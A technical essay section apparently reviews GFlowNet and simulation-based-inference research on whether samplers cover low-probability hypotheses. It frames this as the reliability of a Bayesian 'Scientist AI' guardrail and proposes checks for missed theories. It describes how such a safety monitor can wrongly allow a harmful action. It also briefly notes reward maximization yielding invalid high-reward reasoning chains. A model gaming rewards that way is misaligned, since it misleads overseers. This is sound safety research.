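Adaptive complementary exploration, from *Avoid What You Know*, trains two samplers side by side. The main one learns the target as usual, and the other, the explorer, looks for objects the main one neglects. Dall'Antonia and colleagues want the explorer to avoid regions already learned, which they think the Teacher and the loss-guided method fail to do.

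The explorer uses a cut-off $\alpha$. An object counts as neglected if the main sampler gives it less than $\alpha$ times the flow it should have. The explorer's target is

$$R_{\text{explorer}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(x)^\beta & \text{if } x \text{ is neglected,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ adjusts how strongly it prefers high rewards. The main sampler trains on routes from both, and the explorer's share of the weight shrinks as the explorer runs out of neglected objects. If both samplers reach the minimum of their losses, the main one matches its target exactly.

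In several experiments $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the explorer stops seeking out an object once the main sampler draws it with a fifth of its target probability. For the cautious theory, which has a posterior of 2%, that threshold would be 0.4%. The sampler would no longer miss the theory, but a guardrail that averaged over the sampler's draws would still allow the action.

The paper reports that its method found high-reward objects faster than random moves, a novelty-seeking method or the Teacher, on tasks that include bit strings of length 32 and 64, sequence design and a packing problem. In a space of about $10^{13}$ peptides of up to ten amino acids, the method found roughly ten times as many high-scoring peptides as the others. Most of these tests measure the best discoveries rather than the finished sampler's coverage, but the paper also measures total variation distance on small grids, where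 its method came closest to the target.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that when both samplers have collapsed onto the same set of objects, training pushes the explorer out of that set on average. The size of the push depends on how much a small change in the explorer's parameters would raise its probability of leaving. For an ordinary policy that leaves once in a million attempts, that increase is itself about one in a million, so the push may be far too weak to matter.

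*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* includes a less favourable test of the explorer method. On a small three-ring target, the method covered 16 of 36 modes, the same as plain training. On eight peaks, its distance from the target was slightly worse, at 0.21 against 0.19. The researchers found no public code for the method, so they wrote their own version. They also note that their rings lie close together, whereas the method is meant for widely separated modes. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the method, but they suggest that its advantage depends on the shape of the target.

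### A better update in place of a better search

The main proposal in the information-geometric paper changes how the sampler learns from each batch, but not how it searches. It uses the natural gradient, which limits how far the distribution over routes moves in a step, whereas ordinary gradient descent limits how far the network's parameters move. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the distribution over routes.

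Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information matters for rare routes. In the earlier two-mode example, the second mode had a probability of one in a million, and its log-odds needed to rise by about 13.8. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, averaged over the sampler's own routes, raises the log-odds by about 0.000003 per step. The Fisher information for the choice between the modes is also about one in a million, so dividing by it makes the first step raise the log-odds by 2.8, and about a dozen steps would remove most of the gap.

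In practice, the gain is much smaller. The experiments add a damping constant, typically 0.001, to the Fisher information to keep the division stable. In the example, this cuts the rise to about 0.003 per step, which is a thousand times the rise under plain descent but still slow. The calculation also averages over all possible routes, whereas a real batch samples only some of them. If the batch does not contain the second mode, the natural gradient has no signal about that mode to amplify.

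On the 256 × 256 deceptive grid, which has 2,601 modes, the natural gradient found modes faster than Adam, the optimizer researchers normally use.

| Method | Modes visited by 15,000 steps | Distance from target | Modes visited by 30,000 steps | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,031 | 0.27 | 2,524 | 0.11 |
| Natural gradient | 2,405 | 0.28 | 2,564 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 2,572 | 0.26 | 2,601 | 0.19 |

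Doubling the training nearly closed Adam's gap in modes and brought Adam closer to the target than the natural gradient. More computation therefore helped here, but 30,000 steps with 16 routes each amount to about seven routes per grid cell, a ratio that no sampler of realistic theories could approach.

On the three-ring target, the sampler trained with the natural gradient covered 24 or 25 of the 36 modes, compared with 16 for plain training. A cell counted only if the finished sampler gave it at least a tenth of its correct probability, which is a stricter rule than the one for the deceptive grid. Despite the added modes, the sampler came little closer to the target overall, with total variation distance falling only from 0.36 to about 0.35.

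Changing the loss can have a similar effect. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) give the forward and backward policies unequal weights in the balance condition and report up to ten times as many modes. If the weights stay unequal, however, the trained sampler may no longer draw objects in proportion to reward, so they return the weights to equality later in training.

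### Inferring unseen modes from known ones

All these remedies would need less search if a network could infer where the remaining modes are. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three known modes that seem to lie on a regular grid. A learner that detects the pattern may guess that a fourth lies at the empty position. They think this is why amortized samplers could do much better than MCMC, provided the space is "sufficiently structured".

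A small test supports part of this. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) used a space of 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, small enough to compute every correct flow. They hid some of the larger graphs, along with everything that could be built from them, and trained networks to reproduce the flows on the rest. They conclude that the flows have a structure that helps networks generalize. They acknowledge that the test favours the networks, because they computed the correct flows from the whole space, so some information about the hidden graphs leaked into the training data. They also found that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training, which most of the remedies above rely on.

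The parity landscape is a harder test. Each coordinate is a number from 0 to 15, written in four binary digits. In the paper's example, an object is a mode if, at each digit place, an even number of its ten coordinates have a 1. For any nine coordinates, exactly one value of the tenth completes a mode, so a random guess at the tenth has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Neighbouring cells don't indicate where the strictest modes are.

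With subtrajectory balance, two independent samplers found 91 million distinct modes. Even if they used the whole budget of 262 million routes, more than a third of their draws were new modes, compared with a sixteenth for random guessing. A network the size of the experiment's has only about 110,000 weights, far too few to store 91 million modes. If the runs used the example settings, the samplers must have learned a good part of the rule, which is the kind of inference Jain and colleagues describe.

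The count of 91 million modes, 0.13% of the total, does not show that the samplers could reach every part of the landscape. A sampler that always left the first coordinate at zero would miss 15 of every 16 modes, but it could still reach the same count because more than four billion modes would remain.

Inference also needs some examples to start from. The spikes on the sparse landscape follow an even simpler pattern: each coordinate is 1 or 14, and every combination occurs except all 1s. A sampler could easily infer the rest from a few dozen spikes, but most methods had trouble finding any.

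In the parity landscape, one rule determines where every mode is, so a sampler that learns the rule from the easy modes has also learned where the hard ones are. Plausible theories may not share such a rule. In the patch example, finding the theories that blame a memory leak and faulty hardware does not help a sampler find the theory that two programs are writing to the same database.

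## Results on real posteriors over hypotheses

Researchers have trained GFlowNets to sample causal graphs, evolutionary trees and chains of reasoning. These resemble a guardrail's theories more than grid cells do, because each explains some data and has a prior and a likelihood. Researchers know the exact posterior only in the smallest cases, so most studies report something easier to measure than coverage.

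### Causal graphs with five variables

In 2022, Deleu and colleagues checked their causal-graph sampler against the exact posterior on graphs with five variables. Only 29,281 such graphs exist, so a computer can calculate each graph's reward and divide it by the total. They generated 20 random graphs, drew 100 observations from each, and trained a GFlowNet on each dataset, using a replay buffer and some random moves.

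They then compared the sampler's estimates of three probabilities with the exact values: that an arrow joins two variables, that a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, and that one variable belongs to the other's Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all the rest useless for predicting it. The estimates correlated strongly with the exact values for all three.

This agreement would remain even if the sampler missed a cautious theory. If the sampler dropped one graph with a posterior probability of 2% and drew all the others in the right proportions, none of these probabilities would change by more than 0.02.

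The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a better test because it compares the whole distributions. If a sampler misses a small share $m$ of the posterior, its divergence is at least about $0.35\,m$, or 0.007 for a missing 2%. In the experiments by Whitammer and colleagues, off-policy training reduced the divergence on five-variable graphs to about 0.0005, so the graphs that sampler missed held at most about 0.15% of the posterior on average. The on-policy sampler, with a divergence of 0.277, could have missed about half of the posterior.

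So a GFlowNet can cover a posterior over causal graphs almost completely when the space is this small and training includes some randomness. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, includes a test of this kind that uses 100 observations per dataset and reports both the divergence and the correlations.

### Eleven proteins

Deleu and colleagues also tried graphs with 20 and 50 variables, of which there are about $10^{72}$ and $10^{425}$. They didn't know the posterior, but they knew which graph had generated the data, so they counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse, on average, to turn a sampled graph into the true one. The GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and variational methods at both sizes, but its results varied more at 50 variables, partly because the neural network underfitted.

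A dataset of 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells shows how misleading this count can be. There are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible graphs on 11 variables, and the reference is a 17-arrow graph that biologists had proposed. On average, the GFlowNet's samples were 22.9 changes away from the reference, and a simple MCMC program's samples were 22.7 away. A variational method called BCD Nets had the best score, 18.1, but its 1,000 samples contained only two distinct graphs. A graph with no arrows would score 17, which is better than every method in the comparison.

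Graphs that fit the same records equally well, like the two barometer theories, form a Markov equivalence class, and with the score used here the exact posterior gives every member of a class the same probability. BCD Nets returned one graph from each of two classes. DiBS, another variational method, never returned two graphs from the same class. The GFlowNet returned several members of many classes, much as MCMC did. This is encouraging for a guardrail, because graphs in the same class can predict different effects for the same action. However, MCMC found a class that scored higher than any in the GFlowNet's samples. Even an exact sampler can miss the best class if the posterior is spread over very many classes.

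Earlier researchers had calculated the exact probability of every arrow, without listing the graphs, for a version of the protein data with 5,400 measurements under nine experimental conditions. A random arrow from the reference graph had a higher exact probability than a random absent arrow 81.6% of the time. The figure was 70.0% for the GFlowNet's probabilities and 66.5% for MCMC's, and would be 50% for guessing. The GFlowNet's posterior was therefore clearly wrong, but this score doesn't show which graphs were responsible.

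The larger dataset may be part of the problem. Deleu and colleagues report that their sampler became harder to train as the data grew, because a single arrow could then greatly raise or lower a graph's reward. A guardrail would presumably learn from far more than 5,400 observations.

### Scores that favour dropping unlikely theories

In *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024) examined whether the usual scores indicate closeness to the posterior. They used five variables, few enough to calculate the exact posterior, and ran each of several methods 60 times. One method combines a GFlowNet with variational inference.

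With five observations per dataset, the methods that did well on the usual scores, which compare results with the true graph, were not the closest to the exact posterior. The exact posterior scored worse than some of its approximations. With 100 observations, ranking methods by these scores agreed much better with ranking them by closeness to the exact posterior, especially when the data could in principle identify a single graph. These scores are thus least reliable when many theories remain plausible, which is when it matters most that a guardrail keeps them all.

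The exact posterior can have a higher error than a sampler that misses unlikely possibilities. Suppose the data leave a 2% chance that a certain arrow exists. The exact posterior includes the arrow in 2% of its samples, so a sample is wrong about it with probability $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$, or 3.9%. A sampler that never includes the arrow is wrong only 2% of the time, about half as often.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that use the posterior, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. These tasks are closer to what a guardrail does.

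Work published since then still relies heavily on the old scores. In *SVI-DAG*, Zinage (2026) motivates representing uncertainty over causal graphs by citing the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. His variational method includes a step meant to stop it from settling on one mode, and he reports results competitive with five other methods. But the scores compare samples with the one true graph, so they can't be used to tell whether coverage improved.

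*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* tests GFlowNets on problems with 10 and 15 variables, which have about $4 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{41}$ possible graphs. It reports the average reward of the best 100 graphs found and how much those graphs differ from one another. Adding a local search for high rewards raised the average reward of the best 100 but made them more alike. The paper also uses 32 random batches of 128 graphs to estimate the total variation distance. Those 4,096 graphs are unlikely to include a good graph that the sampler misses, whether they come from the sampler or are drawn uniformly at random.

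*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) trains a GFlowNet on the protein data and uses its distribution as the prior for a system that questions a human expert. If the GFlowNet gives a graph a millionth of the probability it should have, the expert's answers would have to favour that graph by a million to one just to correct the error.

### Evolutionary trees

An evolutionary tree is a hypothesis about how species descended from common ancestors, and biologists infer it from DNA sequences. *PhyloGFN* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) trained GFlowNets on eight standard datasets with 27 to 64 sequences each. The number of possible tree shapes ranges from about $6 \times 10^{31}$ to $10^{103}$, and every tree also needs a length for each branch. The sampler starts with the separate sequences and repeatedly joins two groups under a common ancestor.

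The exact posterior is unknown for these datasets, but the reward of any tree is easy to compute. Zhou and colleagues therefore collected trees from another method, VBPI-GNN, which builds trees from a list of promising shapes prepared in advance. To obtain less probable trees, they made 30% or 50% of its choices random. For these trees, they measured the correlation between log reward and the log probability assigned by the GFlowNet. Because the trees did not come from the GFlowNet, this check could have revealed high-reward trees to which it assigned too little probability.

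| Test trees | GFlowNet, range over eight datasets | VBPI-GNN, range over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No random choices | 0.62 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| 30% random choices | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 50% random choices | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 0.77 |

The lowest GFlowNet figure in every row is from the DS7 dataset. On the other seven datasets, the correlation was at least 0.90, even for the least probable trees.

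This is unusually direct evidence about improbable hypotheses, but a correlation can hide a serious gap in coverage. If a sampler gave one family of trees a hundredth of its correct probability, the log probabilities for that family would all be too low by 4.6. That shift would hardly affect the correlation when the log probabilities in a test set range over hundreds of units, but it would be enough to remove a cautious theory from all three harm estimates described earlier.

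Zhou and colleagues also estimated the logarithm of the total reward from 1,000 of the sampler's own draws. Their estimate was lower than that of MrBayes, a standard MCMC program, by 0.5 on DS1 and by 27 on DS7. If a sampler covered 98% of the posterior perfectly and missed the rest, its estimate would be only 0.02 too low. The estimates vary by more than that between repetitions, so they could reveal the failure on DS7 but not the loss of a single theory. The researchers later improved their results by letting branch lengths vary continuously instead of in fixed steps.

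Missed trees are easier to count in a simpler version of the task, where the best tree is the one that requires the fewest mutations. PAUP\*, an established search program, found between 1 and 21 trees tied for best in each dataset, and the GFlowNet found exactly the same ones. This comparison covers only the highest-reward trees, and PAUP\* is not guaranteed to have found all of them.

Guerra, Palaparthi and colleagues (2025), in *Amortizing Structure Discovery with Generative Flow Networks*, apply GFlowNets to the cognitive science question of which structure best organizes a body of knowledge. They train a GFlowNet to sample from an existing posterior over structures. Searching that posterior previously required hand-made rules. Their results are preliminary, come from synthetic data and include no coverage figures.

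### Chains of reasoning in language models

A guardrail for general use would probably need theories written in something like ordinary language. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models to sample explanations in this form.

"Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models" treats a chain of reasoning as the hidden link between a question and its answer. In one task, the question is a sentence from a film review, such as "A deeply moving storyline", and the answer is whether it is subjective or objective. A possible chain is that the review expresses personal feelings. The reward of a chain is the probability that the original language model gives to the chain followed by the correct answer. A copy of the model then learns to sample chains in proportion to this reward. To answer a new question, the system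 draws ten chains, gets an answer from each and takes the majority vote. This resembles how a guardrail would average over theories.

The only exact check was on a much easier task. The researchers asked a six-billion-parameter model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers and a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. An exact sampler would also show about 0.0001 in the 512,000 draws they plotted, because of counting noise. Missing even one number would have produced a divergence of 0.01, so the trained model had kept every option, although each had only 1% of the probability. But numbers this short are easy to find by chance, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about $10^{94}$ 20-item sequences.

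Nobody knows the true posterior over real chains of reasoning, so Hu and colleagues report answer accuracy instead. With 20 labelled reviews, GFlowNet training reached 81%, compared with 69% for ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead with 50 reviews, at 90% against 88%.

The difference was larger in arithmetic. The model wrote its calculation step by step, using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers.

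| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95% | 75% | 41% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| Reward maximization | 31% | 14% | 6% |

The researchers put 50 worked solutions in the GFlowNet's replay buffer, which helped it find good chains. High accuracy also doesn't require broad coverage, because one valid calculation is enough to get a sum right. But a guardrail could have many valid explanations of why an action is safe and still lack the one that shows why it is unsafe.

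In the arithmetic task, reward maximization produced high-reward chains that were not valid calculations. The language model that supplied the rewards could not distinguish good reasoning from bad. A guardrail could not rely on recomputing rewards with such a model to expose spurious theories.

When Hu and colleagues sampled continuations of a sentence, the GFlowNet's were more probable and more varied in meaning than those the standard methods found with the same number of samples. This diversity measures how much the samples differ from one another, so it doesn't show how many good continuations the sampler missed. Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem, especially for more complex chains. *Proof Flow* (2024) extends the approach to formal proofs and suggests that sampling with less compute would let a system search more of the possible proofs in the time available.

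### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Scientists often have a simulator that turns hidden parameters into observations but no formula for the likelihood. In simulation-based inference, they run the simulator many times and train a neural network to estimate the posterior. These networks are usually not GFlowNets, but they also have to learn a posterior that nobody can calculate.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested seven methods on seven problems, including the masses of colliding black holes and the spread of an infection. Each problem had at most three unknown parameters, all continuous. In each repetition of the test, they drew parameter values from the prior, simulated an observation from them, and found the learned posterior's 95% credible region, which is the smallest region to which the posterior assigns 95%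 probability. If the posterior is right, these regions contain the true values in 95% of repetitions. A method whose regions contain them in only 80% is overconfident.

The researchers repeated this at levels from 5% to 95%, with training sets of about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was generally worse with fewer simulations, but using many simulations did not guarantee a cautious posterior.

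Methods that choose new simulations based on their current estimate were often among the worst. The researchers suggest that when an early estimate wrongly excludes some values, the method stops simulating them and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. On-policy GFlowNet training can fail in the same way.

Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently improved coverage, though the average could still be overconfident. Suppose one of five networks assigns the cautious theory from the guardrail example its correct weight of 2%, and the other four assign it no weight. Its average weight is then 0.4%. The product rule would still reject the action, but the posterior average and the credible-set maximum would allow it.

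Another remedy is to recalibrate. If a network's 99% regions contain the truth 95% of the time, scientists can use them as 95% regions. This works well when the posterior is slightly too narrow, but it does little for a missed mode, because a region grows by adding values in order of the probability the network assigns them, and those in a missed mode are added last.

Later results are better. *GenSBI* (2026) trained newer networks on a million simulations and found coverage close to the stated level on five standard problems. One of them, Two Moons, has a posterior made of two separate crescents. But the crescents are about equally probable, so the problem doesn't test whether a network can find a small mode next to a large one.

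A good result is stronger evidence for a guardrail when it comes from more repetitions. If a posterior always missed 2% of the probability but was otherwise exact, its 95% regions would contain the truth 93.1% of the time. Hermans and colleagues used at least 5,000 repetitions for networks that handle any observation, which is enough to detect this difference. They could run only 300 for methods that have to start again with each observation, so random variation could easily hide the difference.

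An average over all observations can also hide failures on a small subset of them. If dangerous situations made up 1% of the test cases and the posterior were always wrong in them, overall coverage would fall by only about one percentage point. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) therefore recommends checking coverage separately for different kinds of observation.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that perfect posteriors are out of reach and that methods should aim to avoid overconfidence. In a guardrail, as in simulation-based inference, a posterior that is too wide retains false hypotheses, but one that is too narrow can exclude the true one.

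### Theories with a few percent of the weight

None of these studies reports what fraction its sampler found of the hypotheses with a posterior probability of a few percent. The protective theory in the guardrail example falls in this range, with a posterior probability of 2%.

| Study | Number of hypotheses | Exact posterior known? | Main result | Improbable hypotheses tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
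| Deleu and colleagues, five variables | 29,281 | Yes | Strong correlation for arrows, paths and blankets | No |
| Deleu and colleagues, proteins | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | For arrows only, in one dataset | Arrow ranking 0.70, against 0.82 for the exact posterior | No |
| Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | 29,281 | Yes | Usual scores unrelated to accuracy when data are scarce | No |
| *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes* | $4 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{41}$ | No | Higher rewards but less diversity with local search | No |
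| Zhou and colleagues | $6 \times 10^{31}$ to $10^{103}$ tree shapes | No | Correlation of 0.62 to 0.99 | Yes, by correlation |
| Hu and colleagues, arithmetic | All strings of text | No | 95%, 75% and 41% correct | No |
| Hermans and colleagues | Continuous | No | Every method overconfident somewhere | No |
| *GenSBI* | Continuous | Reference samples | Good coverage on five problems | No |

Researchers could obtain the missing figure for five-variable graphs with little computation. They can use the exact posterior to find every graph with a weight between, say, 1% and 5%. Because there are only 29,281 graphs, a program can also calculate exactly how often the sampler would produce each one by adding up the probabilities of all the routes to it. Dividing that probability by the graph's posterior weight would show whether the sampler had underweighted any graph in that range by a factor of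 two or more, which was enough to make the average misleading in the guardrail example.

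## Checking for missed theories when the posterior is unknown

Someone deciding whether to approve a sampler for a guardrail won't have the exact posterior that the five-variable tests relied on. They can't compute the EUBO either, because it requires draws from the true target. But they can usually compute the reward of any one theory, simulate data from it, and retrain the sampler to see whether the results change. That is enough for several checks, and the one that takes the least compute requires only a single theory.

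### A theory written by hand

An engineer writes down a theory that ought to be plausible, perhaps based on a past accident, and estimates how often the sampler would produce it. Waiting for it to turn up among the samples could take millions of draws. Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, give a quicker way. A program starts from the finished theory $x$ and uses the backward policy to draw $K$ routes back to the start. The sampler's probability of producing $x$ is then approximately

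$$q(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{P_F(\tau_k)}{P_B(\tau_k \mid x)}.$$

Dividing by the backward probability accounts for the routes the program did not draw. The engineer compares the result with $R(x)/Z_\theta$, the probability the theory should have if the learned normalizing constant is right.

In the patch example, two routes lead to theory C, each with a backward probability of 0.5. If the sampler takes each route once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for each is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is also 0.0002. A sampler that has learned only theories A and B will have a $Z_\theta$ of about 0.021, which makes the expected probability of C 0.006/0.021, or 0.29. The sampler therefore underweights C by a factor of about 1,400.

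The correct posterior of theory C is 0.22, not 0.29. The learned constant $Z_\theta$ is too small because it leaves out theory C's reward. An engineer who doesn't trust $Z_\theta$ can compare two theories instead. Theory A has twice the reward of theory C, so it should appear twice as often, but this sampler produces it almost 3,000 times as often.

The estimate can raise false alarms. Suppose a graph has four arrows, and therefore 24 routes, and the sampler always adds the arrows in the same order. It produces the graph 2% of the time, which is the correct rate. The ratio is 0.02 × 24, or 0.48, on the route the sampler uses and practically zero on the others. Ten backward routes would miss the sampler's route about 65% of the time, leaving the estimate close to zero. With 100 routes, this would happen only 1.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same estimate for evolutionary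 trees, note that its logarithm is too low on average.

False reassurance is much rarer. The estimate is correct on average and never negative, so it has at most a 1% chance of being 100 or more times the true value. An engineer can therefore be fairly confident in a good result, but should recheck a bad one using more routes. The calculation is exact when each object has only one route, as with text written from left to right.

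This check covers only theories that somebody has thought of. It is also weaker if the engineers have trained the sampler on routes to the same theories, as Bengio suggested, because a pass then shows only that the sampler retained what they gave it. To avoid this, they would have to keep some theories out of training for use in the check.

### Planted theories

For a broader check, the engineers use synthetic problems in which they know one of the answers. They choose a theory, simulate data from it, train the sampler on those data and see whether the theory appears within a fixed number of draws. They repeat this with many theories and count how many the sampler recovers.

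Suppose the sampler has no misses on 300 test problems. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The result therefore rules out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Ruling out a miss rate above one in a million would require about three million problems without a miss.

A planted theory is often too easy to find because it generated the data. With plenty of data, it will hold most of the posterior, whereas the cautious theory in the guardrail example holds 2%. A more relevant test would simulate data from a benign theory, construct a rival with about a fiftieth of its reward, and check whether the sampler finds the rival. If only 60 of the 300 problems are of this kind and the sampler recovers all 60 rivals, the upper limit on the miss rate for such theories is about 5%.

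The number of draws also matters. In 200 draws, an exact sampler has a 1.8% chance of missing a theory with a posterior of 2%, which would give about five false misses in 300 problems. With 1,000 draws, there would be almost none.

The amount of computation this test needs depends on whether the sampler can handle new data without retraining. Most of the GFlowNets described so far learn the posterior for one dataset, so testing on 300 problems takes 300 training runs. The test then measures how well the training method works, not whether the network that will be deployed has missed any theories. A GFlowNet that takes the dataset as an input could avoid this retraining, but Zhou and colleagues leave that for future work.

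The 1% limit also applies only to theories like the planted ones. Suppose the engineers plant only faults in single programs, but a tenth of the theories that matter involve several programs interacting, and the sampler always misses these. The sampler can still score 300 out of 300 while its real miss rate is 10%.

### Two runs compared

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. An engineer can do the same with two separately trained samplers. If the first finds 80 modes, the second finds 75, and 60 appear in both, then the second found 60 of the first one's 80, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the modes, the total is 75/0.75, or 100. In general,

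$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{modes in run 1} \times \text{modes in run 2}}{\text{modes in both}}.$$

The two runs together found 95 different modes, so the estimate suggests that both missed another five.

The calculation assumes that a mode missed by one run is no harder for the other to find. This is unlikely to hold for samplers, because modes far from the starting point, or behind a stretch of poor theories, are hard for every run to find. Suppose there are another 100 modes that each run finds only 5% of the time. The first run would find about 85 modes in total and the second about 80, with about 60 in common. The estimate would rise to 113, but the true number would be 200. If neither run could reach the difficult modes, the estimate would stay at 100.

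Separate runs can also share an error when the network's design causes it. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a common type of network for graphs. The sampler has to choose between two graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network gives the same score to the two moves that lead to them. The sampler therefore picks each graph half the time, however long it trains and whichever random seed it starts from.

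To make the comparison more informative, engineers should vary the network, loss and source of exploration between runs. They shouldn't use samplers trained to differ from each other, like those in *Mixture of GFlowNets*. If such a pair found 80 and 75 modes with only 20 in common, the estimated total would be 300 even if only 135 modes existed.

The coverage estimate is most useful when it is low, because a small overlap between ordinary runs shows that each is missing a good deal. A high estimate is weaker evidence, since both runs could be missing the same theories.

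### Counting rarely seen samples

It is tempting to look for missing theories by studying the rare ones in a single large sample. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this with one division:

$$\text{probability that the next draw is new} \approx \frac{\text{theories seen exactly once}}{\text{number of draws}}.$$

If 10,000 draws contain 40 theories that appear only once, about 0.4% of the sampler's probability is on theories that have not appeared yet.

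The Good–Turing method estimates how much of the sampler's own distribution the draws have missed, but the guardrail depends on how much of the posterior they have missed. Suppose the cautious theory has a posterior probability of 2%, but the sampler gives it a probability of one in a million and divides the rest among 50 variants of the benign theory. In 10,000 draws, each variant will probably appear many times and the cautious theory will almost certainly not appear. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, although 2% of the posterior is missing.

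The calculation doesn't use rewards. If the data gave the cautious theory no support and the sampler rightly ignored it, the draws and the estimate would be the same.

The estimate does help engineers decide how many draws to take. If it is still 5% after 1,000 draws, another 1,000 will probably produce new theories from among those the sampler can generate. The estimate is less useful when the space is so large that nearly every draw is new, unless the engineers first group similar theories.

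### A long Monte Carlo run

An MCMC program doesn't learn from the sampler, so it can be a partly independent reference. The engineers run it on the same rewards for as long as is practical, then look for theories that it visits often but the sampler seldom produces. They can use the first check to get the sampler's probability for each of these theories. The run is therefore useful even if it spends the wrong proportion of its time in each region.

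But MCMC seldom crosses between separate modes unless, as Zhang and colleagues note, its designers already know how the modes are arranged. Suppose the only way from the benign theory to the cautious one passes through a theory with a millionth of the benign theory's reward, and the program chooses among 20 possible changes at each step. It will move to that intermediate theory about once in 20 million steps, and half the time it will then return to the benign one. If we ran it ten times for a million steps each, always starting at the benign theory, there would be a 78% chance that no run reached the cautious one.

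If every run misses the same theory, the runs can still agree with one another. Standard convergence tests measure whether runs agree and how varied their samples are, but Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* that this does not guarantee correct sampling. Henrique and Mesquita, in *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, call MCMC "notoriously hard to diagnose". Starting the runs from very different theories helps if someone can supply a theory near each mode.

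Comparing estimates of the total reward is too imprecise to replace this search. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, MrBayes's estimates of the log total reward varied by 0.18 to 2.4, depending on the dataset, while losing 2% of the posterior would lower the log total by only 0.02.

### Ranking the true theory among the samples

Like the coverage tests by Hermans and colleagues, simulation-based calibration checks the sampler's whole distribution on data simulated from theories drawn from the prior. For each simulated dataset, a program uses the sampler to draw, say, 99 theories that might explain the data. It then computes a number for each theory, such as its predicted probability of harm, and counts how many of the 99 numbers are lower than the one for the theory that generated the data. If the sampler is exact, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99.

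Theories often tie because many of them predict the same thing. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) breaks ties by picking a rank at random among the tied places, so the test also works for discrete theories.

Suppose the prior gives the benign theory 98% and the cautious one 2%, the data favour neither, and the sampler always returns the benign theory. When the benign theory is true, all 99 samples tie with it and its rank is random. When the cautious theory is true, its predicted harm is higher than that of all 99 samples, so its rank is always 99. In 1,000 simulations, rank 99 should come up about 10 times if the sampler is correct, but with this sampler it comes up about 30 times, which is easy to see. With only 100 simulations, it would come up about three times instead of once, which could be chance. If the missing theory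 held 0.1% instead of 2%, rank 99 would come up about 11 times instead of 10, even with 1,000 simulations.

The errors this test can catch depend on which number it ranks. A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior passes for any number that depends only on the theory. Modrák and colleagues show that ranking the likelihood of the data exposes this error after a handful of simulations. Smaller errors are harder to catch. When their test posterior ignored one of 20 data points, ranking the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

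As in coverage tests, averaging over all datasets can hide errors. If a sampler overstates harm for one kind of data and understates it for another, the ranks can still be even overall. Modrák and colleagues consider separate tests practical mainly when only one kind of data matters, because splitting the simulations leaves few for each kind. A guardrail's designers might reasonably concentrate on data that resemble dangerous situations.

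They also prove that any error would be detectable from the ratio of a theory's correct posterior probability to the probability the sampler gives it. They call this check impractical because it requires the correct posterior. For a GFlowNet, however, the reward can replace the posterior, because the normalizing constant doesn't affect how the ratios rank. The backward-route estimate gives the denominator. A missed theory would have a huge ratio and rank at the top whenever it was the true one, whether or not it predicted harm, but it would have to be the true one often enough to stand out.

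Researchers often test less than this. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports evenly distributed ranks for each of three parameters over 999 simulations, and notes that this test would not catch an error in how the parameters vary together.

#### TARP

Lemos and colleagues propose a related test, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). For each simulated problem, the program picks a random reference point and counts how many samples lie closer to it than the truth does. With causal graphs, the distance could be the number of arrows that differ. If the true graph differs from the reference by three arrows and 120 of 1,000 samples are closer, the fraction for that problem is 0.12. Over many problems, these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

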